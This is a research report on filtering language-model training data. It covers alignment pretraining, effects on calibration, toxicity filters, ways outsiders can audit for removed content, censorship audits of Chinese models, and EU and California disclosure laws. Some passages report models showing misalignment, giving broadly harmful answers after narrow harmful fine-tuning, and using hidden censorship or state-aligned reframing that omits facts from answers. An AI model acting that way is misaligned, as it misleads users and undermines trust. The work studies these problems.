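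The bad examples made the base model slightly worse on the article scenarios, but after post-training that model did better than the unfiltered one, possibly because a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But the timing of the text can matter as much as its content. When the team added bad examples only near the end of base-model training, misalignment on the article scenarios stayed above 42 percent even after post-training.

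The good examples also closely resembled the test. Fiction worked much less well, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points. When the team later trained the models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, all of them began to give harmful answers on other subjects. In the test, the models chose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

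### Criticism of AI companies

The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed any document that named OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind or certain AI safety organisations. It also removed documents that mentioned an AI or a robot together with a word such as "dangerous" or "manipulates". The aim was to catch nearly all negative portrayals of AI. Such a filter would remove a newspaper investigation of an AI company, a lawsuit against it and most arguments for regulating it, as well as favourable articles about it.

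A university group can run this experiment without suspicion, but an AI company would have a conflict of interest. The company has a sound safety reason to keep its models from imitating malicious machines, and a commercial reason to keep them from learning what its critics say. The same word list would serve both purposes, so outsiders could not tell from it which one the company intended.

Chen and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, suggest that future work could remove research papers on how AI systems might deceive people or sabotage their work, as well as documents that encourage such behaviour. They present this as an idea to test, and it is much narrower than removing criticism of AI. It is not evidence that Anthropic or any other company removes such criticism from the training data of its commercial models. Public documents would not settle whether any company does, because developers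 disclose so little. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several leading developers that mentioned filtering harmful text and found that none explained precisely what it had removed or how much.

The results in *Alignment Pretraining* weaken the safety argument for a broad filter. If adding examples of well-behaved AI achieves most of the benefit, a company has little need to remove criticism of itself. It could also filter more narrowly and keep reports about its finances or its treatment of workers, which contain no examples of misbehaving AI. But adding text creates a similar conflict of interest. A company that fills 1 percent of a corpus with stories of trustworthy AI may also make its model too ready to assure users that AI is trustworthy, an effect the study did not test for.

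### From subjects to beliefs

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on precise technical facts than on tendencies because such facts appear in a small share of documents. A model that never reads those documents has little chance of working the facts out. A tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, requires no precise facts, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text.

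A test of this idea used two models from the Safety Pretraining project, which had trained one of them without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to mislead with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The result supports the idea but doesn't establish it, because the test covered only one pair of small models, with 1.7 billion parameters each.

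The specific facts of a religion or political movement are easier to filter out than its general attitudes. A filter could remove most pages about the Council of Trent, a sixteenth-century meeting that defined much Catholic doctrine, because they use distinctive names. But the idea that people have a duty to forgive appears in novels, obituaries and advice columns that never mention the Church. A word list cannot find it there, and a classifier strict enough to find it would also remove much ordinary writing about families and friendship. Token filtering would not help much either, because the idea often comes from a whole story rather than a particular phrase.

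None of the four teams removed a religion or an ideology, so their results give only indirect evidence of how well such a filter would work. The closest evidence is the work on AI's behaviour, in which adding 1 percent of new text changed the base models far more than removing 9 percent of the old text. The experiment with Chinese state-scripted news also changed a model's answers by adding a small amount of text. Adding documents that express an outlook will probably do more to make a model reflect it than deleting documents that do not.

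Adding false text is less reliable than removing text. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous biology papers with errors and trained filtered models on the results, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that because each paper was rewritten separately, the errors were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief. A rewriter with a settled worldview would make similar changes on every page, so models might learn its version more easily.

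An excluded belief would also be easier to restore than knowledge of hazardous biology, because most churches and political parties publish their teachings online for free, while an attacker has to find or pay for specialist biology papers.

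## Effects on accuracy and calibration

Rathi and Radford, among others, found that removing a technical subject from the training data barely lowered models' scores on other subjects. But people who filter by worldview usually expect that removing false or offensive text will make a model more accurate. Even if it does, users also need the model's confidence to match how often it is right.

### The argument that bad text is worthless

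In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) argues that racist rhetoric, conspiracy theories, descriptions of gore and ideological manifestos have "approximately zero mutual information with useful knowledge". Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If Young is right, training on such text hardly helps a model with anything else, so developers lose little by removing it.

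Young proposes repeating the filtering over several rounds. Developers train a model, have it score every document against a written statement of what is acceptable, remove the documents that fail, and train a new model on the rest. If each round removed 80 percent of the remaining harmful text, three rounds would leave less than 1 percent of it. The process ends when a model flags nothing in its own training text. This only makes the model and its corpus consistent with each other, and Young accepts that a badly written statement would lead to a poor selection of documents.

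Young also offers a limit on how much useful text this would cost:

share of useful documents kept ≥ 1 − (share of harmful documents removed × documents that are both / useful documents)

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 useful documents and 1,000 harmful ones, with 100 counted in both groups. By this formula, removing half of the harmful documents loses at most 0.5 percent of the useful ones. The loss would be 1 percent, twice that limit, if the 500 removed documents included all 100 that are also useful. The formula also leaves out collateral removal, which can exceed the intended removal when the unwanted text is rare.

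Young's proposal depends on a model recognising harmful text after training on very little of it. Young expects such text to stand out as unusual but ran no experiments, and experiments with toxicity filters give some reason for doubt.

### Toxicity filters and 4chan

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of text. For the toxicity tests, they started from a version of C4 without its word-list filter. They scored each document from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a toxicity classifier, and removed documents that scored above a threshold. After pretraining, they trained each model further to answer questions and compared its scores with those of a model pretrained on all the documents.

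| Documents removed from C4 | Data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, moderate filter | 73% | +1.2% |
| Lowest quality, strict filter | 46% | +0.7% |

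Longpre and colleagues note that the toxicity filters may have lowered scores by leaving less data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the quality filters removed at least as much text, yet scores rose. The kind of text removed probably matters too. Documents with high toxicity scores were longer on average than the rest and rated higher for quality. Books, for example, contain well-edited prose along with swearing and sex.

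Toxicity filtering also made the models worse at identifying toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. The models that identified it best had been pretrained on data from which the least toxic documents were removed. This is a problem for Young's proposal, in which each round relies on a model trained on cleaner text to judge what remains.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added offensive text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent. They trained two copies of each model. The 4chan posts made the base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to reduce afterwards.

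The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan posts to models trained on data with 10 percent 4chan posts. Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Prediction error is measured on ordinary web text, and lower is better.

| Later treatment | Toxicity score, no 4chan | Toxicity score, 10% 4chan | Prediction error, no 4chan | Prediction error, 10% 4chan |
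|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity with the same internal patterns as unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. More examples would give toxicity a more distinct pattern. The results of weak steering fit this explanation well, since it reduced toxicity far more in the model trained with 4chan data and did almost no extra damage to its predictions. But strong steering damaged that model's predictions more, which fits the explanation less well.

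Adding 4chan posts to the training data had little effect on accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects on which random guessing scores 25 percent, scores rose from 31.2 percent with no posts to 32.8 percent when posts made up 20 percent of the data, then fell to 31.4 percent when they made up 25 percent. The average on eight other tests stayed at 51 or 52 percent. These tests do not cover the conspiracy theories that circulate on 4chan, so the results are much more relevant to filtering offensive text than to filtering false text.

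### Junk is not the same as falsehood

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtering, but models with 330 million or more parameters did best on the unfiltered text if trained for long enough. These larger models even benefited from extra documents with randomly shuffled words, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

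Ordinary filters are still useful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only with about 2,000 times the computation they attribute to the largest training runs. They also expect false text to affect models differently from junk. A model can learn to distinguish gibberish from normal prose, but if its training data states often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France, it will learn that.

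One paper argues that false claims are uncommon in web text. For sets of exam questions, it matched web documents by keyword and used GPT-5 mini to judge whether each supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, 5.89 supported it and none contradicted it. If these figures are typical, removing falsehoods would do little for accuracy on textbook subjects. But exam questions have settled answers, and the balance may be very different for vaccines or elections, where people most want to filter.

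### What calibration means

A well-calibrated model is right on about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. If it is right on only 70, it is overconfident. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being very accurate, for example if it is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why base models tend to be well calibrated. Pretraining rewards a model for giving each statement a probability that matches how often it occurs in the text. If a model's higher probabilities were consistently too high, scaling them down would reduce its prediction error, and training tends to make such adjustments. Post-training can make calibration worse, as reinforcement learning did for GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

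Their analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model that matches the text also matches the truth. When text is filtered by worldview, a model can match the text without matching the truth.

Suppose 70 training documents support a claim and 30 dispute it. A model whose confidence matches the share of supporting documents is 70 percent confident in the claim. If a filter removes 27 of the 30 disputing documents, 70 of the remaining 73 support the claim, and the model becomes 96 percent confident, though the facts have not changed. If the filter instead removed nine-tenths of the documents on each side, 7 supporting and 3 disputing documents would remain, and the model's confidence would stay at 70 percent.

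Suppose there are 100 such claims, of which 70 are true. The model gives the majority view each time and gets 70 right, with or without the filter. Its accuracy is the same, so a test that only counted correct answers would show no change. But with the filter, the model is 96 percent confident in answers that are right 70 percent of the time.

This example is idealised, because models learn from wording, context and related facts as well as from the number of documents on each side. Agreement among documents also doesn't guarantee truth, since 70 articles may all repeat one mistaken press release. Removing documents can also improve a model. If the supporting side were right about 96 of the 100 claims, 96 percent confidence would be well calibrated. But the model's confidence depends on how thoroughly the selector removed the other side, while its accuracy depends on how often the selector's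 side is right.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

A model would depend less on the mix of claims in its corpus if training favoured true statements over equally common false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Each corpus had 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

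Krestnikov trained small models from scratch and measured how much probability they gave the correct solution:

share = probability of the correct solution / (probability of the correct solution + total probability of all the wrong solutions the generator could produce)

A model that only mirrored its text would score 50 percent.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
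| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models favoured correct answers over scattered errors, but not over answers that followed the consistent wrong rule. The smaller models also gave probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the text, so their low scores do not show a preference for error. Most of the shortfall below 50 percent in the last column arises because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter and therefore more probable.

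An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims, which Krestnikov has withdrawn. That version compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50 percent and each of ten wrong answers 5 percent. The correct answer easily beats any one wrong answer, although the ten together are just as probable. Two experiments had seemed to show that models reject more complicated systems of error more strongly. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success in these comparisons from 47 to 79 percent, but its share of the probability stayed at 48 percent. The other experiment used false rules that required a model to memorise more numbers, and its result failed in a similar way.

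The main result had one exception. When a false rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in each problem and left the later steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 55.6 percent. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent errors models fail to reject.

The main pattern also held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct solution's share was 54 to 57 percent against random errors and about 50 percent against a consistent rule. It fell to between 43 and 45 percent when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the text gave. Even then, the model with 474 million parameters assigned the correct solution a higher probability than that wrong answer.

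The proportion of solutions on each side strongly affected which side models preferred. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs. When 80 percent followed it, they preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs. A filter that removes one side of a dispute also changes the proportion on each side.

Krestnikov found no preference for truth in ordinary prose either. For this test, a program swapped names consistently in half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

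These results support removing an internally consistent falsehood, such as a detailed conspiracy theory, because training may not correct it. Training may not correct selectors' own mistakes either, since these are also likely to be consistent, like those of the single model Musk wanted to use to rewrite xAI's corpus. However, the experiments used small models and artificial mathematics. A false belief about the world may be easier to reject because it conflicts with much else in a large corpus.

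### Invented answers

When a model lacks a fact, it may invent one. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will do this even if their training text is free of errors. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Filtering can increase these errors by removing all, or all but one, of the documents that mention a fact.

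Missing text is only one cause of invented answers. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced false statements by older models to training text. When models named the wrong universities for US senators, the right ones were often in the corpus. Some inventions had a source in the training text. Of 73 non-existent software packages that the open model OLMo recommended, the names of 28 appeared there, for instance as the name of a file in someone's project. Invented meetings between historical figures had almost no source, since the two names rarely appeared in the same document.

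Post-training seems to strongly affect whether a model declines to answer when it lacks information. When asked about such meetings, GPT-4 declined every time, OLMo 34 percent of the time, and Alpaca, an early chat model, only 13 percent. Filtering does not necessarily prevent this kind of training. Rathi and Radford report that developers could still train the filtered models to handle medical questions as intended.

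Developers have had little incentive to teach models to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for that answer, so a model scores higher by guessing. They propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target of 90 percent, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0.

This helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The filtered model in the example above is 96 percent confident, so it would answer every question. With 70 percent of its answers right, it would lose an average of 2 points per question. A model trained on both sides would be 70 percent confident, so it would decline to answer and lose nothing.

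### The missing measurement

No direct measurement of calibration in a model filtered by belief appears to have been published. The nearest studies filtered or labelled text for other reasons. Two of them used expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

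If a model gives half its answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of them right, and gives the other half with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right, its average calibration error is 10 percentage points.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) tested fine-tuning only on articles whose licences freely allow reuse. This cut the training set from 2,657 articles to 1,431 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, with no detectable change in calibration error. However, the developers adjusted each model's confidence after training, which could have hidden a difference in calibration. An article's licence is also weak evidence of its views. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) added descriptive labels to training text instead of removing any. It found no significant difference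 in calibration, but it used artificial languages with no facts to be right or wrong about.

*The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on general web text with models trained on web pages selected for educational value, and tested whether each model was more confident on the tests where it scored higher. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, educational filtering raised the accuracy of models with 240 million parameters by 5 points but lowered the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.68 to −0.12. In models with 1 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy by 4.4 points and raised the correlation by 0.16.

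With only four tests in that category, these correlations can vary widely by chance. They also cannot detect uniform overconfidence, since a model that was 30 points too confident on every test would have a perfect correlation of 1. Testing the effect of one-sided removal would require two matched models, one trained on both sides of many disputes and the other on only one side. Researchers could then compare their confidence on claims that later evidence had settled.

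## Whether outsiders can detect filtering

Only the developer of a commercial model can measure a filter's effect by training matched models with and without it, because nobody else has both the filtered and the unfiltered text. Outsiders have to work with what the company releases, which may be only a chat window or may include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and, occasionally, the training text.

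Outsiders can prove that a passage was in a model's training data much more easily than they can prove it was left out. If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage word for word, its training data almost certainly contained that passage. If it can't, the passage may have been missing, or the model may have processed it once among trillions of words and retained little. The model Talkie, for example, recalled only about a third of the events before its 1930 cutoff. An auditor who treated every such failure as proof of filtering would wrongly conclude that most of those events had been removed from its training data.

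### Questions, controls and reference models

Anyone who can chat with a model can test what it knows about a subject. A low score alone is weak evidence of filtering, because the questions may be hard or the model weak. An auditor therefore needs to compare it with the model's score on a control subject of similar difficulty, and with the scores of a reference model that is unlikely to have the same gap. For the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the control might be the 1980 Gwangju uprising in South Korea, in which soldiers also killed protesters.

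Suppose the two models give these shares of correct answers:

| Model | Suspected subject | Control subject |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 45% | 70% |
| Reference | 68% | 70% |

unexplained gap = (reference − suspect, on the suspected subject) − (reference − suspect, on the control subject)

In this example, the gap is (68 − 45) − (70 − 70) = 23 points. The suspected model is probably not just weaker overall, because both models score 70 percent on the control subject. The suspected subject is probably not much harder either, because the reference model scores 68 percent on it. With 200 questions on each subject, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 10 to 36 points. With only 50 questions on each, chance alone could produce a gap this large.

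The auditor should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the suspect model refused 30 of 100 questions and answered 45 of the other 70 correctly, it was right 64 percent of the time when it answered, close to the reference model's 68 percent. Most of the gap between their overall scores would then come from refusals.

A model can have a large gap in its knowledge even if its developer did not deliberately filter by worldview. Text on the subject may be scarce everywhere. Yang and Roberts argue that censorship in China has weakened even Chinese Wikipedia, which the censors do not control. A developer who kept every available Chinese page would still be missing text because of censorship. Publishers may also have blocked the developer's crawler, or an obscenity filter may have removed the subject by accident, as C4's word list removed some pages about same-sex marriage.

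A model suspected of being trained on filtered data may do worse than a reference model on a subject because it has an earlier cutoff date, less training text in the relevant language, or fewer parameters, which tends to hurt knowledge of rare subjects more than common ones. The reference model may also score unusually high because its developers happened to train it on the test questions. A gap between the two models therefore doesn't show that anyone disliked the subject.

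An experiment could rule out many of these explanations. An auditor could publish pairs of web pages about invented clinics, one page urging vaccination and the other opposing it, and toss a coin to decide which clinic appears on which page. After the next model comes out, the auditor would ask it about the clinics. If it recalled far more clinics from the pages urging vaccination, differences in difficulty or date could not explain the gap. The method has serious drawbacks, though. A model may not retain a detail that appears only once in its training data, and developers remove repeated copies. The auditor would also be putting falsehoods about medicine on the web.

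### Audits of Chinese models

Researchers have audited Chinese models repeatedly, mostly by counting refusals and omissions. According to the summary in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. They measured refusals, answer length and how often answers were completely inaccurate, and attributed the differences between the Chinese models and the others to China's rules for chatbots. They also distinguished between refuting a question, avoiding it and fabricating an answer. One would expect a model that lacks the relevant text to fabricate answers, but post-training can also teach a model to give false ones.

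In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They separated hard censorship, such as a refusal or an error message, from soft censorship, in which the answer omits or plays down something important. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience. Hard and soft censorship rarely occurred together, so an audit that counted only refusals would miss much of the soft kind.

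A model's refusal to discuss a subject does not show that text about the subject was missing from pretraining. A model that refuses questions about one massacre but answers questions about others has to recognise that massacre, and post-training is enough to explain the refusals.

Research on DeepSeek-R1 suggests that a model can acquire censorship without any text being removed from its pretraining corpus. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that the model's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. Distillation trains a second model on the first one's answers and leaves the second model's pretraining corpus unchanged. Naseh and colleagues also found the censorship in R1's weights, so it isn't just a filter on the company's servers.

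DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so auditors can compare the two. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found few outright refusals. But the reasoning often included sensitive content that the final answer left out or reworded, especially when a prompt mentioned the Chinese government or used language that could mobilise people. Information that appears in the reasoning can't be missing from the model, which is good evidence that post-training causes at least some of the omissions. The developer may still have filtered other material out of the corpus.

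Results for one version of a model may not hold for another. According to the same audit, earlier researchers found much more censorship in smaller DeepSeek models on a similar set of topics.

### From refusal to reframing

Yang, Liu and colleagues tested nine models that accept images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. They collected 200 images on ten political topics and included 45 low-sensitivity ones, such as the standard portrait of Mao, as controls. Across 21,708 trials, they recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning advancing the government's official account, for example by describing detention camps in Xinjiang as vocational training centres.

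The Chinese models used state-aligned framing 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which of two AI judges rated the answers. The difference was concentrated on sensitive subjects, so a general weakness in the Chinese models is unlikely to explain it. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while state-aligned framing rose, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming more open. A change in policy may explain this trend, but the generations also differ in size and, in one case, architecture.

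Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of state-aligned framing in every model, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral. Tripling the odds would, for example, raise a rate of 10 percent to 25 percent. This is a problem for detecting filtering by comparing a suspect model with a reference model. If both were trained on the same state-shaped Chinese web, they will share some omissions, and the comparison will not reveal them.

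### Output probabilities and weights

Auditors can run many more tests on a model they can download than on one they can only question. Some developers publish the base model, which they have not yet trained to refuse requests. If the base model can describe an event that the chat version won't discuss, the training corpus covered the event.

Phrase completion, the method Waight and colleagues used to find traces of Chinese state text in commercial models, is much weaker at showing that text was left out. Suppose a model can complete 5 percent of the passages in its training text. If an auditor tested it on 20 passages from that text, it would fail on all of them about 36 percent of the time. The auditor would need about 60 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 percent, and even then would have to assume that the model memorises text on the suspected subject as readily as text on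 other subjects.

An auditor who can see a model's output probabilities can test more directly for a missing point of view. The auditor can measure the probabilities the model assigns to essays by a movement's supporters and to essays by its critics, then do the same with a reference model. If a filter removed the supporters' own writing, the suspect model should assign their essays unusually low probabilities, even if it can summarise their beliefs from what critics wrote. The essays would have to be similar in style and date, because unfamiliar wording also lowers the probabilities.

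Membership inference is a way of testing whether a particular document was in a model's training text. The simplest version relies on the model usually assigning higher probability to text it was trained on. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five methods on Pythia models, whose training corpus is public. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. Developers train on most documents only about once, which leaves little trace, and documents outside a corpus often share passages with documents inside it. Some apparent successes came from comparing older documents with newer ones, which a method can tell apart by date without detecting whether they were in the training text.

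Combining weak signals from many documents works better. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) used this approach to correctly identify which collections of text a Pythia model had trained on. Their method requires documents that are similar to those being tested but were certainly not in the corpus, such as an author's unpublished drafts. To check whether a developer had banned a newspaper, an auditor could apply the method to that newspaper and to a comparable one. A clear signal for only the comparable newspaper would suggest a ban, though the developer may simply have failed to crawl the other newspaper's site. The test would also be hard to run because few newspapers have unpublished articles to lend.

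An auditor can distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge by measuring how quickly a model relearns a subject, as the experiments with hazardous biology showed. The auditor should also measure how quickly the model relearns a control subject, for comparison. But even with that comparison, the auditor cannot tell from slow relearning why the knowledge is missing.

### What a tokenizer reveals

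Developers often publish a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, even when they keep the weights secret. Many tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges shows which combinations were most common in the text the developer used to build the tokenizer.

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this order to estimate the mix of languages and computer code in a tokenizer's training text. For example, they estimated that 39 percent of the text used to train the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o was not in English.

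This method could reveal that a developer used very little text in some language. It is unlikely to reveal a missing opinion, because articles for and against a policy use mostly the same words. Filtering with a word list can leave a clearer trace, such as the absence of "sex" from T5's vocabulary. But a developer can build a tokenizer from different text than it uses to train the model, so a missing entry justifies further checking but doesn't prove that the training data was filtered.

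### Checking the data itself

An auditor who has the corpus can search it for a subject, but a low count doesn't show whether someone removed text on that subject or little of it existed. To find out, the auditor also needs the unfiltered version, which Dodge and colleagues had to rebuild for C4.

It is becoming harder for outsiders to check for filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers of recent models mostly do not release their filtering scripts or the results, and that their reports describe the filters in very general terms. Their example is the report on Google's Gemma, which mentions rules and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content" but doesn't define "harmful" or "low-quality".

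A company could also hand an auditor a different corpus from the one it used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a way to detect this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer would give a trusted verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier could rerun short stretches of training to check that they lead from one copy to the next. Models also briefly become better at predicting text they have just processed, so the verifier could test each copy for this effect on the text the developer claims it had just processed.

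This could expose a developer who trained on undeclared text or left out text that it had declared. To detect a filter that the developer applied before the records began, a verifier would also need the raw pages. Common Crawl is public, so a verifier could run the declared filter on the same crawl and compare the result with the declared corpus. The developer would need to explain any difference. Pages that a company collected with its own crawler would be much harder to check, because nobody else has the originals.

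### The European Union's training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from 2 August 2027. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

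Companies do not have to disclose their criteria for filtering out lawful opinions. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) treats "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as confidential and does not require the exact mix of sources. It requires companies to describe in general terms how they remove content that is illegal under EU law, but excludes "data selection practices" from this requirement.

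Two other parts of the form could still give outsiders some clues. A company that uses only part of a large public dataset must say in general terms how it chose that part, though a phrase such as "filtered for quality" might be enough. Companies must also list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a very large news site were missing from the list, outsiders could ask why. But the list doesn't cover ready-made datasets such as Common Crawl, and a company could have removed the site from those too.

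The form also may not reveal that a corpus was rewritten. Its section on synthetic data excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data", and gives the example of adding descriptions to images. A company that had a model correct its training text, as Musk proposed, might argue that this was cleaning.

Companies have been slow to publish these summaries and have left gaps in them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. By July, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI had each published one, according to Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*. Google had answered only three of the six questions about types of source. The companies report all the information themselves, and Maynard notes that nobody has audited it.

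SpaceXAI's August summary describes the most important domains by type, such as educational repositories and government resources, and names only one, X. It identifies one list the company uses when deciding which websites to exclude, the US government's list of markets notorious for piracy. It gives no comparable detail about what "filtered for quality and safety" means.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

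California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. The law, in *California Civil Code section 3111*, lists 12 topics, including whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. It does not expressly require developers to disclose the criteria they used or what they removed.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers filtering in little more than one sentence, which mentions "a variety of techniques" for improving performance and accuracy. A company that removed every article criticising it could write the same sentence if it believed those articles were inaccurate. Anthropic's first filing was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

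xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that it takes property by exposing trade secrets, and that its wording is too vague. xAI also contends that California is trying to influence the viewpoints its models express by targeting the data behind them.

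On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while the case continues. Extracts from the ruling appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Bernal found nothing in the law's wording suggesting that California wanted to influence what models say. He accepted that some people might use the required data summaries to avoid models whose data they think is politically biased, and wrote that consumers are entitled to consider this. But he left open that further evidence might show the summaries to be of little use.

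The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The appeal concerns only whether to temporarily block California's law on disclosing training data. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November and that developers still have to comply with the law.

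Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could threaten AI disclosure rules elsewhere in the United States. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports California on the grounds that the public needs more information about how companies build AI systems.

Even if California wins, its law is unlikely to reveal whether a company filters training data by opinion. A law requiring companies to publish their filtering criteria would be more useful, but it would probably also be easier to challenge. xAI's argument about viewpoints would be stronger against such a law, because deciding which opinions to leave out is closer to an editor's judgement than listing a dataset's sources is.

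### From easiest to hardest to detect

The table ranks six kinds of exclusion from easiest to hardest to find. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, because no one has compared these methods in a single test.

| What the developer did | Most promising test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removed well-known facts | Questions, with a control subject and a reference model | A chat window |
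| Removed a technical subject | The same questions, then relearning speed | The weights |
| Banned a large publisher | Combined membership signals, or a list of scraped domains | Output probabilities, or an honest disclosure |
| Removed one side's own writing | Surprise at supporters' and critics' essays | Output probabilities |
| Rewrote documents | Comparison with the original pages | The corpus |
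| Slightly reduced the share of some opinions | Comparison of the data before and after | Full training records |

Well-known facts are easiest to check because they have agreed answers and most other models can state them. If a model could describe every major protest of the 1980s except one, an auditor would notice the gap within minutes but would still have to rule out post-training as the cause.

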